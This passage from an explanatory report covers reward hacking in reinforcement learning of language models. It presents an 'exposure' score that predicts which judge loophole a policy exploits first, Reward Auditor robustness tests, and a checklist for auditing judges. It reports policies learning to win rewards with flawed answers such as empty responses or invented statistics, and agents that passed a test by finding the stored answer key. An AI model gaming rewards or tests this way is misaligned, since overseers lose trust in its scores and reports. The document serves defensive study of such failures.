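A developer could probe the judge with bad answers before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends this for reward programs, by running a faulty checker and a strict one on the same outputs and logging where they disagree. But when Huang and colleagues probed their judges, the original judge also accepted up to a quarter of some kinds of bad answers, although the policy had never exploited it. A probe can therefore find weaknesses that don't affect training, because training rewards only answers the policy actually writes.

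### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in a measure called exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Here N is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that have a given flaw, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that flaw. Exposure is the expected number of flawed answers the judge rewards per step at the start of training.

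Suppose that a policy writes 256 essays per step, and that the judge has two weaknesses. The numbers are invented.

| Flaw | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay consists only of self-praise | 0.2% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.46 |
| The essay invents a statistic | 3% of the time | 40% of the time | 3.07 |

The policy would probably exploit invented statistics before self-praise, because they earn almost seven times as many rewards. A developer who tested only the judge would worry most about self-praise. If the policy needed 300 rewards to learn a flaw, it would learn to invent statistics in about 100 steps at this rate, and to praise itself in about 650. In practice it would learn both sooner, since each reward makes the flaw more common.

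Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they trained with GRPO on math problems with whole-number answers. The judge had the reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. A hidden program checked which answers were correct. They also measured how often each judge accepted each of 14 known kinds of bad answer, including answers with no content and bare claims to be correct, across 471 problems.

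The policy hardly ever wrote such answers on its own: only 19 of 174,760 fit any of the 14 kinds, too few for a flaw to become common in a 300-step run. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the flaws before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by flawed ones. Each flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. This changed how likely the policy was to produce a given flaw while the judge's false-positive rate for that flaw stayed the same.

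There were 36 main runs with seven judges. Four judges each took part in six runs, which trained every version of the policy once on easy problems and once on hard ones. The other three judges took part in nine runs in total, all on hard problems, and the last three runs were controls without planted flaws. The original policy had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. The researchers recorded every exposure score before training. They counted a flaw as exploited once the share of outputs that were wrong, had the flaw and still passed the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

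The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of a flaw's frequency and its false-positive rate. That flaw had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest frequency in only two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither.

False-positive rates alone were still informative. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, an exploited flaw had a higher false-positive rate than an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, and a higher exposure 97.4% of the time. Ranking the judges by their accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance. Huang and colleagues had already compared two of these judges, an original model and its fine-tuned version. As in their comparison, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%) but easier to exploit. On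 hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions for ten additional runs. In six of these, they planted two flaws, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted exploitation of one flaw, while one of exposure's two factors alone predicted exploitation of the other. Exposure predicted the correct flaw in all six runs, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps.

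In the other four runs, a program rejected any response with one particular flaw, to simulate a developer's fix. Exposure correctly predicted the first flaw exploited in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In two of the runs, the program blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first in the original run. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, before the policy exploited a different flaw. Adding a single prohibition to a judge prompt may delay exploitation by a similarly short time.

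### Why only hard problems were affected

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, probably because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Early in training, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems. An accepted bad answer therefore had a reward well above its group's average, which gave it an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, these judges accepted about two-thirds of answers, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

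A flaw benefits from training only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average answer. Lyu and colleagues built this into a second score:

p × (FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of all the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. In the essay example, invented statistics still come first if the judge accepts 20% of all essays. If it accepts 60%, their score is negative, because the judge accepts only 40% of the essays that contain them. Training would then tend to discourage invented statistics, and self-praise would be the greater danger. This score separated exploited from unexploited flaws slightly better than exposure did, at 99.3%, mainly because it gave lower scores to harmless flaws on the easy problems.

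The evidence is limited to one small policy on math problems with reference answers, and the 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of that policy. The flaws were already known and had to be planted, and no exploitation appeared in the three control runs. Flaws in essays are harder to list and count, since a program can recognize an empty answer but not an invented statistic.

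Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, counting the additional runs, the policy later exploited a second flaw, and each time the judge accepted that flaw more often than the first. A high false-positive rate can therefore become a problem late in a run even if exposure was low at the start. Each judge kept the same prompt throughout, so the study doesn't measure how rewording changes exposure. But the false-positive rate depends on both the judge and the prompt, so a new prompt needs a new audit.

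### Testing for a loss of confidence

Exposure requires a list of bad answers. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a reward model's preference for good answers weakens when the form of the question or the answers changes. Five of its ten changes affect the question, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant link. The other five affect the answers, for example by using synonyms, adding Markdown formatting or translating them.

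The test uses pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The reward model's confidence in the better answer is

confidence = σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse one)

where σ converts the difference into a probability. For each pair, software subtracts the confidence after the change from the confidence before it. The effect size is the average of these drops divided by their standard deviation. If confidence falls by 0.06 on average and the drops have a standard deviation of 0.15, the effect size is 0.4.

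To check whether the drop could be due to chance, the software randomly swaps the before and after confidences within pairs, since their order wouldn't matter if the change had no effect. It repeats this many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a drop at least as strong as the real one. If 4 of 999 shuffles do, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. A reward model fails only if the p-value is low and the effect size is above a tolerated margin. Zang and colleagues also adjust the thresholds for the number of tests, because with ten independent tests at the 5% level, a sound reward model would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

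One study tested 26 reward models, most of them scalar. On chat questions, more than 80% had at least one significant weakness. Changes to the answers did more harm than changes to the questions, and translation and synonym substitution did the most harm. The models' preferences about math and code were much more stable than those about chat and safety.

Zang and colleagues checked whether the test predicts how well a reward model works in training. They took five reward models that had done well on the test and five that had done badly, and used each to train two policies with PPO. One policy was trained on ordinary questions and answers, and the other on questions and answers with the changes mixed in. GPT-4o then compared the two policies' answers, with instructions to ignore style. The worse a reward model had done on the test, the more often the policy trained with the changes lost to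 the other policy (a rank correlation of −0.881).

That correlation is strong, but it is based on only ten reward models, and choosing them from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation. The comparison also shows how much the changes hurt training with a given reward model, not which reward model trains the best policy. Under GRPO, a drop in confidence wouldn't matter if all the gaps between scores shrank by the same proportion.

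Zang and colleagues changed the material being scored but not the judge's instructions. A developer could use the same calculation to compare two wordings of a judge prompt on the same pairs of answers. Because the calculation measures an average drop, it could miss a wording that causes serious errors on a few answers.

### A test sequence

This evidence suggests five checks. The first three are done before training, and the last two during a short trial run and then during the full run. Nobody has tested all five together.

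1. Repeat the prompt. The developer sends the judge the same answers twice, with the settings planned for training, and measures repeat agreement. This reveals noise and provides a baseline for the next check. A judge that makes the same mistake every time will pass.

2. Paraphrase the prompt. The judge scores several answers to each task under a few different wordings, and the developer checks whether their order and relative gaps change, since these determine GRPO's advantages. This catches verdicts that depend on phrasing but misses any flaw that persists under every wording. Changing the style of the answers, as in Reward Auditor and Su's reformatting test, can expose some of those flaws.

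3. Audit flaws by exposure. The developer samples the starting policy on its hardest tasks, counts each known flaw and measures how often the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers, about 5% of what the policy writes in a run. If a flaw appears in none of them, it probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,300 answers. The audit identifies the likeliest first exploit, but it can't find a flaw that nobody has listed, and it becomes outdated as the policy changes.

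4. Hold back a gold judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues scored answers with both the training judge and a gold judge every 20 steps. In one medical run, both scores rose until about step 240. The gold score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The size of the gap proves little, because one judge may simply be stricter, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. Averages can still hide trouble among the highest-scoring answers, which *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) considers the most influential in training, so those deserve a separate comparison. A gold judge also misses any weakness it shares with the training judge, as it did with the refusals that Liu and colleagues found. If both use the same rubric, it misses whatever the rubric omits, so some of its checks should leave the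 rubric out, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

5. Read samples whenever the score jumps. A person can recognize an empty answer or an invented rule even when both judges approve of it, and Wang and colleagues' detection agent can narrow down which steps to read. A few impossible tasks make a suspicious score easier to spot. Wahi describes agents that passed all 47 cases in a contract test, including one that no honest answer could pass. They had found the answer key in stored files, and without access to those files the score was 68.1%. Reading works less well for errors that look plausible, such as an invented statistic. It also misses exploits that spread too slowly to cause a jump, unless someone reads a few answers at regular intervals as well.
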